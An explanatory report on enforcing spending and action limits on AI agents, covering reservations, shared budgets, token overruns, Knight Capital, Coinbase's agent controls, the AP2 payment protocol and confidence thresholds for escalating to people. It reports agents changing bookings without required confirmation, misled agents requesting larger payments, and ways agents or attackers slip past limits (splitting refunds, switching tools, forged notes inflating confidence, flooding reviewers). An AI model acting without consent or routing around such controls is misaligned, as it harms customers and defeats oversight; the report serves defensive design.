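Reservations are especially useful when a person has to decide. Suppose $800 remains when the $700 camera refund goes to an employee, and other agents spend $300 before the employee approves it. The service can check the budget again after the approval, which prevents an overspend but wastes the employee's decision. Peng and Wu simulated approvals that took one second while rival transfers drew on the same budgets. Checking again after approval invalidated every pending approval, whereas reservations preserved them all. But nobody else can use the $700 while it is reserved, so a shop would want reservations to expire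 if nobody answers.

A system can protect one total in this way but leave another unprotected. Peng and Wu also simulated a purchasing department using Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose built-in counter checks and charges each agent's daily costs in one step. That limit held in every run, but in the same runs the agents overspent a team's budget and ordered more of an item than was in stock, because the program read those two figures before the delay and didn't protect them afterwards.

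### When nobody knows whether the money moved

A reservation works only if the service finds out what happened to the payment. Suppose the service sends the $50 refund to a payment processor and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The customer may receive $100 if the service tries again, or nothing if it gives up.

Payment companies handle ordinary retries with an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request and repeats with every retry so that the processor can recognise duplicates. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises retrying with the same key and the same details for up to 24 hours, then stopping to find out what happened. Stripe may delete keys once they are 24 hours old and treats a later request with a deleted key as new, so a retry two days later could pay the customer twice. If a request repeats a stored key with a different amount, Stripe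 returns an error.

This works because a conventional program retries by sending exactly the same request. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent may instead react to a timeout by making a new plan, in which it changes the arguments, splits the request or switches tools. After the $50 refund times out, the shop's agent might try two refunds of $25, or use another tool to issue $50 in store credit. Each of these would normally get a new key, so the processor could not connect it with the first attempt.

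The shop can still block the new plan if it keeps the first $50 reserved. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, does this for resources such as model calls and bytes of data. A timeout or a crash doesn't count as evidence that an operation didn't happen, so the software releases a reservation only if it can establish that the operation never started. If the outcome remains unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the maximum. For order 1042, the $50 would count towards *r*(*o*), so the service would refuse the $25 refunds. It would also refuse the store credit, provided the store-credit tool uses the same total.

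The customer may then have to wait while the service checks the original request with the processor. Zhou and Zhang explain that withdrawing the agent's permission prevents a retry but doesn't establish whether the first payment went through.

### One budget for several agents

Zhou and Zhang also describe a user who allows an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the purchase to two other agents and permits each to buy one. Both keep to their limit, and the user ends up with two items. Similarly, if the shop runs five refund agents and gives each a limit of $2,000 a day, it can lose $10,000 a day.

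All five agents could draw on one shared budget, with atomic reservation to prevent the race described above. Alternatively, the shop could divide the $2,000 among them in advance. As long as the allowances total no more than $2,000, no agent needs to check a shared record.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that divides budgets of dollars, tool calls and tokens among agents. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget, so the two agents can't both use it. An agent with a limited budget can't create another with an unlimited one. This is attenuation, the rule that delegated authority may only narrow, applied to quantities.

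Version 0.0.3 of the library accepted negative allowances, so an agent with $100 could hand over −$50 and be left with 100 − (−50) = $150. The part of the library that runs the agents also ignored a dollar budget that had run out. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4. The refund rule requires *a* > 0 for much the same reason that allowances must not be negative.

Sikaroudi's experiments tested Concordat's other function, making agents follow steps in the required order, so they don't show how well the budgets work. Simulated airline customers at first refused to confirm a change and told the agent to get on with it. An ordinary agent using Claude Haiku 5.5 changed bookings without the required "yes" in 29 of 128 runs, and the Concordat agent never did.

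Dividing a budget among agents can also leave one agent short while others have money left. If five refund agents each start the day with $400 of a $2,000 budget, none of them can issue a $450 refund, so an employee has to handle it even though none of the budget has been spent.

### Sixty-three budget overruns

Developers have already had many of these problems with the money they budget for the model's own computation. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overspent that budget.

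Khan chose 21 open-source projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults, and searched their reports for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "budget". Khan kept 110 of the 167 candidates. These included the 63 incidents, and most of the rest were maintainers' admissions that a limit was missing or users' requests for one. A second person independently classified the entries by type and largely agreed with Khan. The method favoured projects with known problems, so the results show that overruns recur in independently written software but not how common they are.

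Retry loops were the most common cause, with 27 of the 110 entries. Another 22 involved costs that the software measured or reported badly. In 13, the text sent to the model kept growing, and another 13 involved storage problems. Twelve entries came from software with no proper budget, and 11 from agents that delegated to several others. The remaining 12 involved settings that the software silently dropped, or the cost of images and other media. These counts are rough because the two people agreed only moderately about causes. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lost $235 in four days to a loop. The largest loss was about $2,150.

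Some projects limited the number of steps an agent could take, but that doesn't limit how much it spends. In one entry, a single call to a model used as many as two million tokens. Other tools add up the spending but check the total only after each call, because the price depends partly on how much the model writes. An agent with one cent left can then start a call that costs a dollar. If the budget is *B* and the most expensive call costs *c*, total spending can reach almost *B* + *c*, or almost *B* + *kc* with *k* calls running at once.

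Khan ran the same retry loop under five existing tools, some of which limited steps and others dollars. All five exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Khan's own program, which reserves a high estimate of the cost before each call, never exceeded it. PayPal's gateway also records the cost of a call after the response and blocks further requests once spending reaches the cap. An overshoot of a few calls does little harm there. A shop has no reason to accept an overshoot on refunds, because it knows the exact amount of each refund before it pays.

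Khan's standard method of reserving an estimate sets aside four to six times what a call turns out to cost, so an agent may have to stop with much of its budget unspent. The method is also unreliable for models that reason at length before they answer, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the estimate doesn't cover.

Khan also reproduced the race between agents with real model calls. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each call cost 23 units. Without a reservation, all three passed the check before any recorded its spending, and together they spent 69. This happened in all 30 trials, but the trials were nearly identical, so they show how the overspending happens but not how often it would happen in practice. When the program checked the budget and reserved an estimated 31 units per call in a single step, it let one agent proceed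 and refused the other two. When Khan instead divided the budget into three allowances of 20, no agent could start, because each allowance was smaller than the 31-unit estimate.

### Choosing what to count

A fixed dollar cap is a crude limit on refunds. A $500 cap is ten times too high for $50 headphones and too low for a camera that costs more than $500. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language that can base limits on data the agent finds while it works. In its example, the agent must first list recent transactions. It may then send money only to someone who appears there as a sender, and only in an amount that appears in the past week's transactions. The shop can similarly limit each refund to the price of the order.

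Some of the most harmful actions cost nothing, so limits on money don't stop them. Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool for exporting customer records. One export could contain 50,000 names and addresses, and a limit of ten exports a day would still allow half a million records. The shop has to limit the number of records, which the data service can count before it returns them. Small exports add up just as small refunds do, so the shop needs a daily limit on records as well as a cap on each export.

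The number of dollars or records involved doesn't show whether the shop can undo the damage. If the shop has a backup, restoring a thousand deleted orders may take an afternoon, but emailing one customer's address to a violent former partner can't be undone. The sample policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore includes reversibility, along with a maximum amount for each class of action and a running total of spending over the session. Under such a policy, a shop could let its agent place a $100 order automatically and still require a person to approve a deletion that spends nothing. Each action sent for approval adds to a queue that the shop must pay employees to review.

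Whoever installs a tool should label its actions as reversible or irreversible, because a misled model could label a permanent deletion reversible. The shop can also make some actions easier to reverse by delaying them. If every refund waits an hour before the money leaves, an automatic stop can cancel those still waiting.

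## How do payment and trading systems hold an agent to its limits?

Stockbrokers let software send orders without human approval long before anyone built AI agents. In 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because nothing connected its limits to the program that sent the orders.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what went wrong at the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

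Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the flag that had turned Power Peg on, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, that server ran the old code, which no longer stopped when a customer's order was full.

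The router had only 212 orders to fill, but it sent millions over 45 minutes. Those orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

The Knight account that collected these stray trades had a position limit of $2 million, but no automatic check enforced it. Such a check would have stopped the router almost at once, because the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average ($6.65 billion over 2,700 seconds). Knight relied instead on employees watching a screen that showed trades only after they had happened, didn't display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails that included the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

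Knight also checked orders before they reached the router, but this didn't help because the fault was in the router itself. It didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A shop would make the same mistake if it checked each refund request but then let a faulty payment program pay it a thousand times.

In one attempt at a repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. An automatic stop would have given its engineers time to find the fault while the router was idle.

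### The market access rule

Knight was the first firm that the SEC charged under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, and it paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC had adopted the rule in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to:

- reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
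- reject orders whose price or size is out of range, either singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must keep the limits on credit and capital under its "direct and exclusive control". It may hand some of its other regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but not these limits. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

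If a customer's trades have used *e* dollars of credit, unfilled orders could use another *u*, and a new order is worth *v*, a broker with a credit limit of *K* can apply the first requirement by accepting the order only if

*e* + *u* + *v* ≤ *K*.

The middle term does the same job as a reservation in the refund budget. Knight's position limits left it out, as the SEC noted.

Most of this carries over to AI agents. The last check should come immediately before an action takes effect, cover the total as well as each action, and block the action without waiting for a person to notice. Whoever runs the agent also needs to ask what happens if a part fails. Knight's compliance review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and it never considered that the router might malfunction. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke of its enforcement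 division said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component failed and what would limit the harm.

Some of these controls don't carry over well to AI agents. Every order to an exchange has a quantity and a price, so software can easily add orders up, but an agent's emails and deletions have no price. Knight's router repeated the same kind of order, which a duplicate check can catch. An agent may respond to a failure by trying something different, as Zhou and Zhang pointed out. The router also couldn't look for another route to the market if a check blocked its orders, while a capable agent with other tools might be able to. The rule also doesn't require trades to be sensible, so a customer or their agent can lose everything while staying within a credit limit.

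### Coinbase's Agent Controls

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, now applies similar checks to AI agents. In June 2026 it launched Coinbase for Agents, which lets customers connect an AI app such as Claude or ChatGPT to their accounts and have it trade cryptocurrency, shares and derivatives. At launch, Coinbase promised that customers could "soon" set a maximum trade size and a spending limit. It announced those settings, called Agent Controls, on November 11, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026).

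A Coinbase customer can cap the value of each order and the total value of orders over a rolling 24 hours. With caps of $100 and $1,000, an agent could place ten $100 orders in that period, and Coinbase would refuse the eleventh. The third setting, auto-stop, halts the agent's trading when the portfolio has lost more than a chosen percentage. With a 5% threshold, trading would stop if a $10,000 portfolio fell below $9,500, and the agent could not trade again until the customer turned trading back on. The Paypers reports that a fourth setting, not yet available, will restrict the kinds of product an agent can trade.

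The portfolio can lose more than 5% even after auto-stop triggers, because it still holds whatever the agent bought and the price can keep falling. The 24-hour cap limits how much the agent trades rather than how much it loses. A $1,000 purchase might lose $20 by evening if the coin is widely traded, or nearly all its value if the coin is obscure.

According to its documentation, Coinbase enforces order limits on its own servers and checks edited orders as well as new ones, so an agent can't get around a limit by placing a $50 order and then changing it to $5,000. If Coinbase can't work out what an order is worth, it refuses the order. It values each order on submission and leaves out fees, so an order to buy at the market price can end up costing more than the estimate. Customers who want an exact cap on such a purchase can have the agent specify the amount to spend. Coinbase doesn't cap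 orders if the customer sets no limits.

The limits don't apply when an agent closes a position, and they never block a cancellation. This is sensible because a cap that prevented an exit could trap the customer in a losing trade. However, the exemption means a misled agent can still sell a good position at a bad time.

An agent can read its limits, but only the customer can change them, through a Coinbase account protected by a password and a second login step. This protection would be weaker if the customer also let an agent control a browser already logged in to Coinbase.

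Coinbase also recommends a simpler limit, a separate portfolio for the agent that holds only as much money as the customer is willing to lose. This works whatever the agent trades and however often, as long as the agent has access to nothing else. At present, though, these portfolios are only for buying and selling cryptocurrency outright, and futures trading has to use the customer's main portfolio.

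### Paying for data

Agents connected to Coinbase can also buy market data from a list of approved providers using USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. Coinbase limits each payment to 5 USDC. The payment tool accepts a lower limit for a single request but has no setting for a daily or session total. Coinbase suggests telling the agent how much it may spend in total, but warns that its servers don't enforce that instruction. Unless another control on the account stopped it, an agent stuck in a loop could spend 500 USDC in 100 payments.

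Coinbase offers a separate wallet for agents that does have a session limit. The owner sets this limit and a maximum for each call, and the agent can't change either. The agent can pay for services that use the same payment system but can't send money to an address of its choosing, which removes the easiest way to steal the money.

In the payment system that AWS documents for its agents, a user can also revoke an agent's access to a wallet at any time, after which the agent can no longer sign transactions from it. Revocation depends on somebody noticing a problem, whereas a session limit applies automatically. Neither recovers money already spent, and Coinbase's data payments are irreversible once they settle.

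### What a customer signs under AP2

Coinbase can check every order because every order passes through it. But a shopping agent might buy from any of thousands of shops, with a card from any of hundreds of banks, and no single company sees every purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an attempt to enforce limits in that setting. Google announced it in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is now developing it. Its designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model involved as a potential attacker.

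The customer states the limits in a mandate, a digitally signed document that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines two types. The shop checks the checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The credential provider (the bank or digital wallet that supplies the means of payment) checks the payment mandate, which covers how much the agent may pay and by what means. Each mandate is "open" while it contains only limits and "closed" once it specifies an exact purchase. Descriptions from the 2025 launch refer to "intent" and "cart" mandates instead.

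Suppose a customer wants the shop's $50 headphones if the price drops to $40, and doesn't want to keep checking. The purchase would then go as follows:

1. The customer's agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair of the headphones and an open payment mandate for at most $40.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model in it, shows both drafts to the customer. The customer approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. The signed mandates name the agent's own cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
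3. The price drops. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of the items and the price.
4. The agent creates closed mandates for that cart and signs them with its key. Both contain a hash of the shop's record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. The provider checks the signatures and compares the purchase with the customer's limits. If everything matches, it issues a token for this payment, which it may obtain from the card network after passing the mandate on.
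6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks that they match the current cart and the customer's limits on items, then starts the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this cart and takes the money. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

A customer who is present at the time of purchase skips the open mandates and signs the closed ones directly after reviewing the final cart. A shop or credential provider that can't tell whether a purchase fits the limits can escalate by returning an error that brings the customer back to decide. If the checking software doesn't recognise a limit, AP2 treats that limit as failed.

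| Limit in the mandate | Example | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted shops | Either of two named shops | The shop |
| Items and quantities | One pair of headphones, black or white | The shop |
| Amount | At most $40 | The credential provider and, where involved, the card network |
| Payee and means of payment | This shop, with this card | The same |
| Date of payment | During April | The same |
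| Repeat purchases and budget | Monthly, at most 12 times, $1,000 in all | The same |

These checks enforce whatever the customer approved in the second step, even if it was a mistake. The agent drafts the mandates, and if it has been misled, it could ask for $400 instead of $40. The trusted surface will show the $400, but the customer has to read it. In one version of the scheme, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the customer approves, so shops and banks must trust that company to keep the key away from the agent.

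Software could also misread the amounts. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50, which looks like dollars. The definition of the budget names a currency but doesn't say whether the amount is in dollars or cents, and its example is 1000.00. If one company's software writes a $40 maximum as 4000 and another's reads that figure as dollars, the customer's limit becomes $4,000.

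### Who keeps the running total?

Suppose a customer lets an agent reorder $40 of coffee beans whenever they run low, from any of three shops, with a budget of $100. The agent misbehaves and orders from all three at once. Each shop checks its own checkout mandate and finds a permitted item from a permitted shop. The budget is in the payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider, so no shop can tell that the three orders come to $120.

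The credential provider can detect that the three orders together exceed the budget if it receives all of them. AP2's budget rule requires that the new amount plus everything already spent under the mandate not exceed the maximum. The provider would therefore approve two orders and refuse the third, provided its updates to the total avoid the race between simultaneous requests.

AP2 doesn't make any one party responsible for tracking the total, however. It requires both the credential provider and, where one is involved, the card network to check the limits. A mandate can also permit several means of payment, and the specification's example lists a card and an account on UPI, India's instant payment system. If a different provider handles each and counts only its own payments, each could approve two coffee orders, and the customer would pay $160 on a $100 budget. The customer can avoid this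 by permitting only one means of payment, or by signing a separate mandate with a smaller budget for each provider.

One-off purchases have a similar weakness. An agent with permission to buy one pair of headphones might approve purchases at two shops at the same time. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first attempt was rejected. But the agent itself must follow this rule, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The specification therefore suggests giving control of the agent's key to ordinary code that checks each mandate before signing it. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to, so a customer can't tell from the protocol alone whether anyone outside the agent's own software is preventing a double purchase.

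### Who pays for a purchase nobody wanted?

A cap on the amount of an order doesn't stop an agent from buying something unsuitable within that amount. An agent could buy the right headphones for $40, and the customer could find that they don't fit. It could also buy the wrong product. In its own tests, Coinbase found that less capable models sometimes did this, such as by ordering ether priced in dollars instead of ether priced in USDC.

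Coinbase runs the checks on an agent's trades, but the customer bears the losses. Its terms make the user "solely responsible" for reviewing and authorising those trades. Knight, by contrast, controlled its own limits and bore the losses when they were missing. A company that doesn't bear the losses has less reason to make strict limits the default, and Coinbase's customers have no cap on orders unless they set one.

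Card purchases may work in much the same way. Aaron Painter, head of the identity-verification company Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks hold the customer responsible for a purchase by an authorised agent, much as if the customer had lent someone the card. This is one executive's account of how banks behave, not a statement of the law, and his company stands to gain from demand for stricter identity checks. Kiplinger adds that American Express is currently the only credit card provider to offer protection against incorrect purchases by AI. Kiplinger also recommends giving the agent a dedicated account with a limited balance, as Coinbase does.

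AP2 supplies evidence for disputes but leaves others to decide how to resolve them and who pays. If the agent had paid $60 under a $40 mandate, the signed records would show that somebody failed to check the limit. If it paid $40 for headphones the customer now regrets, the records would show that the customer authorised the purchase, and the customer would have to rely on the shop's returns policy. In AP2's sample purchase, the shop signs a record that includes a 30-day returns policy, so the customer could prove what the shop had promised when asking the shop's refund agent for the $40.

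## How confident should a system be before it acts without a person?

A refund can be within every value limit and still be a mistake, because the limits check only the amount, not whether the customer deserves it. An employee could review every request, but for a $4 phone case the employee's time costs more than the refund. With a confidence threshold, the employee reviews only the requests where the likely loss is greater than the cost of the review.

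### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a review costs *c_r*, a wrong action costs *c_e*, and a right action costs nothing. The system estimates a probability *p* that its proposed action is right. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c_e*, and escalating costs *c_r*. Acting is at least as cheap when (1 − *p*)*c_e* ≤ *c_r*, which rearranges to

*p* ≥ 1 − *c_r*/*c_e*.

If a review costs $5 in employee time and a wrong refund costs the shop its full amount *a*, the confidence threshold is 1 − 5/*a*.

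| Refund | Confidence needed to pay without review |
|---|---|
| $20 | 75% |
| $50 | 90% |
| $100 | 95% |
| $500 | 99% |

For refunds below $5, the formula gives a negative number, so the shop should pay them without review. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey, states the general condition that the rule makes sense only if handing a case to a person costs less than getting it wrong. The shop still needs its running totals, because an attacker can request many $4 refunds.

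The idea comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned a cost to each kind of error and to each rejection, so that a machine could decline to read a character when a guess was too risky. Researchers call this a reject option. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies it to language models that must either carry out their own decision or pass it to a person. Its first theorem is that, if the model's confidence is accurate, 1 − *c_r*/*c_e* is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. The proof compares the two costs for a single case, as above, and they are equal only at that value. However, the optimum is unique only if the model's confidence in some cases is close to it. If the shop's agent only reports 80% or 99%, every threshold between those figures leads to the same decisions.

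### The same rule as a limit on amounts

Solving for the amount instead of the probability gives

*a* ≤ *c_r*/(1 − *p*).

The shop should pay a refund automatically only if the expected loss is no larger than the $5 cost of a review. At 95% confidence, the largest such refund is 5/0.05 = $100, and at 99% it is $500. A confidence threshold and a value limit are therefore two forms of the same rule. The shop's $500 cap suits an agent that is right 99% of the time, but if the agent is right only 95% of the time, automatically paying a $500 refund loses $25 on average to save a $5 review.

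The result is sensitive to errors in *p*. If the agent reports 95% confidence but is right only 85% of the time, the break-even amount is 5/0.15, or about $33. The shop would keep paying $100 refunds automatically and lose an average of $15 on each.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's second theorem shows that if a model overstates every probability by the same amount *μ*, its threshold is in effect lower by *μ*, and that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. In the proof, raising the threshold slightly from some value *τ* sends more cases to a person, and each one costs *c_r* to review and saves (1 − *τ*)*c_e* in expected errors. The saving exceeds the review cost below the optimum and is smaller than it above, so any move away from the optimum raises the total. Overstating confidence can cost far more than understating it, though. An agent that understates its confidence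 wastes at most a $5 review per request, while one that overstates it by ten points will pay a $500 refund when the true probability that the refund is correct is 89%, for an expected loss of $55.

An attacker can also exploit the formula. If a forged note in the order raises the agent's confidence to 99.9%, the limit becomes $5/0.001 = $5,000, which would allow the payment that the fixed cap was meant to stop. The fixed cap therefore has to apply regardless of the confidence score.

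### What the formula assumes

The derivation needs calibrated confidence, meaning that about 90% of the refunds the agent scores at 90% are right. Chow assumed that the designer knew the true probabilities. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues later found that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates are far off, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case. Language models' estimates are often off, and most of the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested were overconfident.

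The formula also holds only if the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer makes the same costly mistake with probability *e*, the expected cost of escalating is *c_r* + *e* × *c_e*, and the threshold falls to 1 − *e* − *c_r*/*c_e*. For a $500 refund, a $5 review and an employee who wrongly approves 3% of requests, the threshold drops from 99% to 96%. If the employee approves everything, the review adds $5 to the cost without preventing any mistakes.

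Finally, setting the threshold requires knowing the costs of a mistake and of a review, and both vary. A wrong refund may cost less than its amount if the customer returns the goods, or more if the customer tells others how easy it was. If checking a claim about a missing parcel requires a call to the courier and costs $15, the threshold for a $100 refund is 85% instead of 95%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a more general form of Chow's rule, in which the review cost depends on the case.

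### How much to automate

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests for $50 refunds. The agent is 99% sure of 600 of them, 95% sure of 200, 80% sure of 100 and 60% sure of the last 100, and its confidence is accurate. The shop can automate only the 600 requests the agent is most sure of, or it can also automate some of the less certain ones.

| Automated | Wrong refunds paid | Error rate among automated | Cost of errors and $5 reviews |
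|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6 | 1.0% | $2,300 |
| 800 | 16 | 2.0% | $1,800 |
| 900 | 36 | 4.0% | $2,300 |
| 1,000 | 76 | 7.6% | $3,800 |

Automating 800 refunds costs the least, which matches the 90% threshold for a $50 refund. Average accuracy can mislead, because with 900 automated, 96% of the automatic refunds are right even though the last 100 added are right only 80% of the time. Each of those 100 costs $10 in expected errors to save a $5 review.

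Reviewing more cases brings diminishing returns. Handing the 100 least certain requests to a person prevents 40 wrong refunds, handing over the next 100 prevents 20, and handing over the next 200 prevents only 10. Chow made this relation exact in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that when the error rate is plotted against the share of cases handed over, the steepness of the curve at any point equals the error probability of the borderline cases.

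A shop that can't put a price on errors can set a target instead. It might automate as many refunds as possible while keeping errors among them below 2%, or automate exactly 80% with as few errors as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both targets lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's costs: act when the expected loss is below a threshold, and hand over to a person when it is above. Cases exactly on the threshold may have to be decided at random to hit the target precisely. To meet either target, the score only has to rank cases correctly. An agent that reports 99% confidence when it is right 90% of the time, and 90% when it is right 70% of the time, can still meet a 10% error target, provided the shop sets the threshold by checking results instead of taking the percentages at face value.

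### Paying, asking and declining

So far the agent has either paid or asked an employee, but it could also decline. Let *q* be the probability that the customer deserves the refund, and let *d* be the cost of refusing one who does, in complaints and lost business. Paying has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*a*, declining costs *qd*, and asking costs *c_r*. The agent should then

- pay if *q* ≥ 1 − *c_r*/*a*;
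- decline if *q* ≤ *c_r*/*d*;
- ask an employee in between.

For a $50 refund with *d* = $100, the agent pays when *q* is above 90% and declines when it is below 5%. For an $8 refund with *d* = $10, the two ranges overlap, so asking is never the cheapest option. Paying and declining cost the same at *q* = 44%, so the agent should pay above that and decline otherwise.

The method extends to any number of options. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) plots the expected utility of each option as a straight line against the probability, and the thresholds are the points where a different line becomes the highest. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied similar ideas to office software with LookOut, a scheduling assistant that combined automation with direct control by the user.

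Doctors use the same structure. In a model that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1980, a doctor does nothing if a disease is unlikely enough, treats without testing if it is likely enough, and orders a test in between. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows how the two thresholds depend on the test's accuracy. A less accurate test is worth ordering over a narrower range of probabilities, and a less accurate employee is likewise worth consulting over a narrower range.

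### When reviewers are busy

If the shop's employees have time for only 100 reviews, they can't check all 200 requests that fall below the 90% threshold. Their best option is to review the 100 requests at 60% confidence and let the agent pay the 100 at 80%. This raises the total cost from $1,800 to $2,300. Hiring someone to do the other 100 reviews would cost $500 and prevent $1,000 in wrong refunds.

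When amounts differ, the employees should start with the refunds that have the largest expected loss, *a*(1 − *p*), where *a* is the amount and *p* is the confidence, rather than those with the lowest confidence. The expected loss is $10 for a $500 refund at 98% confidence and $6 for a $20 refund at 70%.

Reviewing one request also delays the others in the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a reviewer who checks an AI's draft only if its probability of error exceeds

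*θ*/(*κK*),

where *θ* is the cost of the delay that an hour of checking causes, *κ* measures how quickly checking reduces the risk, and *K* is the cost of an error that gets through. A busier queue raises *θ*, so the reviewer lets riskier drafts pass. In one of their calculations, risky drafts become more common, and the cut-off rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer is behaving sensibly in the model, but the checks become least strict when errors are most frequent. An attacker could bring this about on purpose by flooding the shop with doubtful requests.

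An alternative to lowering standards is to limit each reviewer's load, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. For the shop, customers wait longer for their money, which is usually better than paying the wrong customers.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, points out that the threshold and the staffing have to be planned together. Suppose an employee can review 12 requests an hour, and arrivals and review times vary randomly, as standard queueing models assume. With 10 escalations an hour, the average wait is 25 minutes. With 11 it is 55 minutes, and with 12 or more the queue grows without limit. A small change in the threshold can add those one or two escalations an hour. SARC also requires the system to refuse an action by default if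 nobody can review it while it is still reversible.

According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. These transcripts record what agents have already done, not requests waiting for approval, but they illustrate how scarce human attention can be.

Agents that ask the same person for help shouldn't each apply their own threshold independently. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study agents that lack a piece of information and can search for it, ask a person or carry on with other work. They prove that no rule based on each agent's situation alone is optimal, because one agent's question delays the answers to the rest. An agent with other work may be better off asking early, since it can keep working while it waits. In 864 simulated cases,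 their coordination method had an average cost 18–31% lower than three common rules for when to ask.

### Choosing a threshold from past cases

Conformal methods set a threshold by counting mistakes in past cases, so they don't need calibrated confidence. Suppose the shop has 999 past requests that employees have checked, each with a risk score from the agent, where a higher score means more doubt. The shop wants wrong automatic refunds to make up at most 1% of all requests. A method called conformal risk control picks the highest threshold *τ* for which

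(*W*(*τ*) + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *n* is the number of past cases, *α* is the target rate and *W*(*τ*) is the number of wrong refunds with a score of *τ* or less. With *n* = 999 and *α* = 0.01, *W*(*τ*) can be at most 9. The shop raises the threshold until any further increase would let through a tenth wrong refund. The extra 1 in the formula treats the next request as if it will go wrong.

The method guarantees that the next request has at most a 1% chance of ending in a wrong automatic refund, on average over possible sets of past cases. It requires exchangeability, which means that the past requests and the next one were equally likely to come in any order. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the threshold then becomes so strict that the agent pays very little automatically.

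*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for agents that operate a phone. One model scores the risk of each tap or text entry. If the score is too high, a second model chooses whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider or abort. The paper describes a 1% target as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but its formula divides by all proposed actions, including blocked ones. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the system allows only 100, the target would still be met if ten of those were harmful, which is 10% of the actions the agent took.

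Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, limits the error rate among the cases that the system acts on, which is closer to what a shop would want to know. That target has an unavoidable price. If the agent is wrong in a share *μ* of all cases and the target is *α*, people must take at least

(*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

of the cases, even if the score picks out the wrong ones perfectly. An agent that is wrong 15% of the time can't reach 5% unless employees handle at least 10.5% of requests. In practice they will handle more, because the score will also flag some good requests.

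Both kinds of guarantee count a wrong $5 refund the same as a wrong $500 one. The shop can instead count each wrong refund as *a*/500, where *a* is the refund amount in dollars. With a $500 cap, this figure never exceeds 1, as the method requires. A target of 0.002 then limits the average loss to $1 per request.

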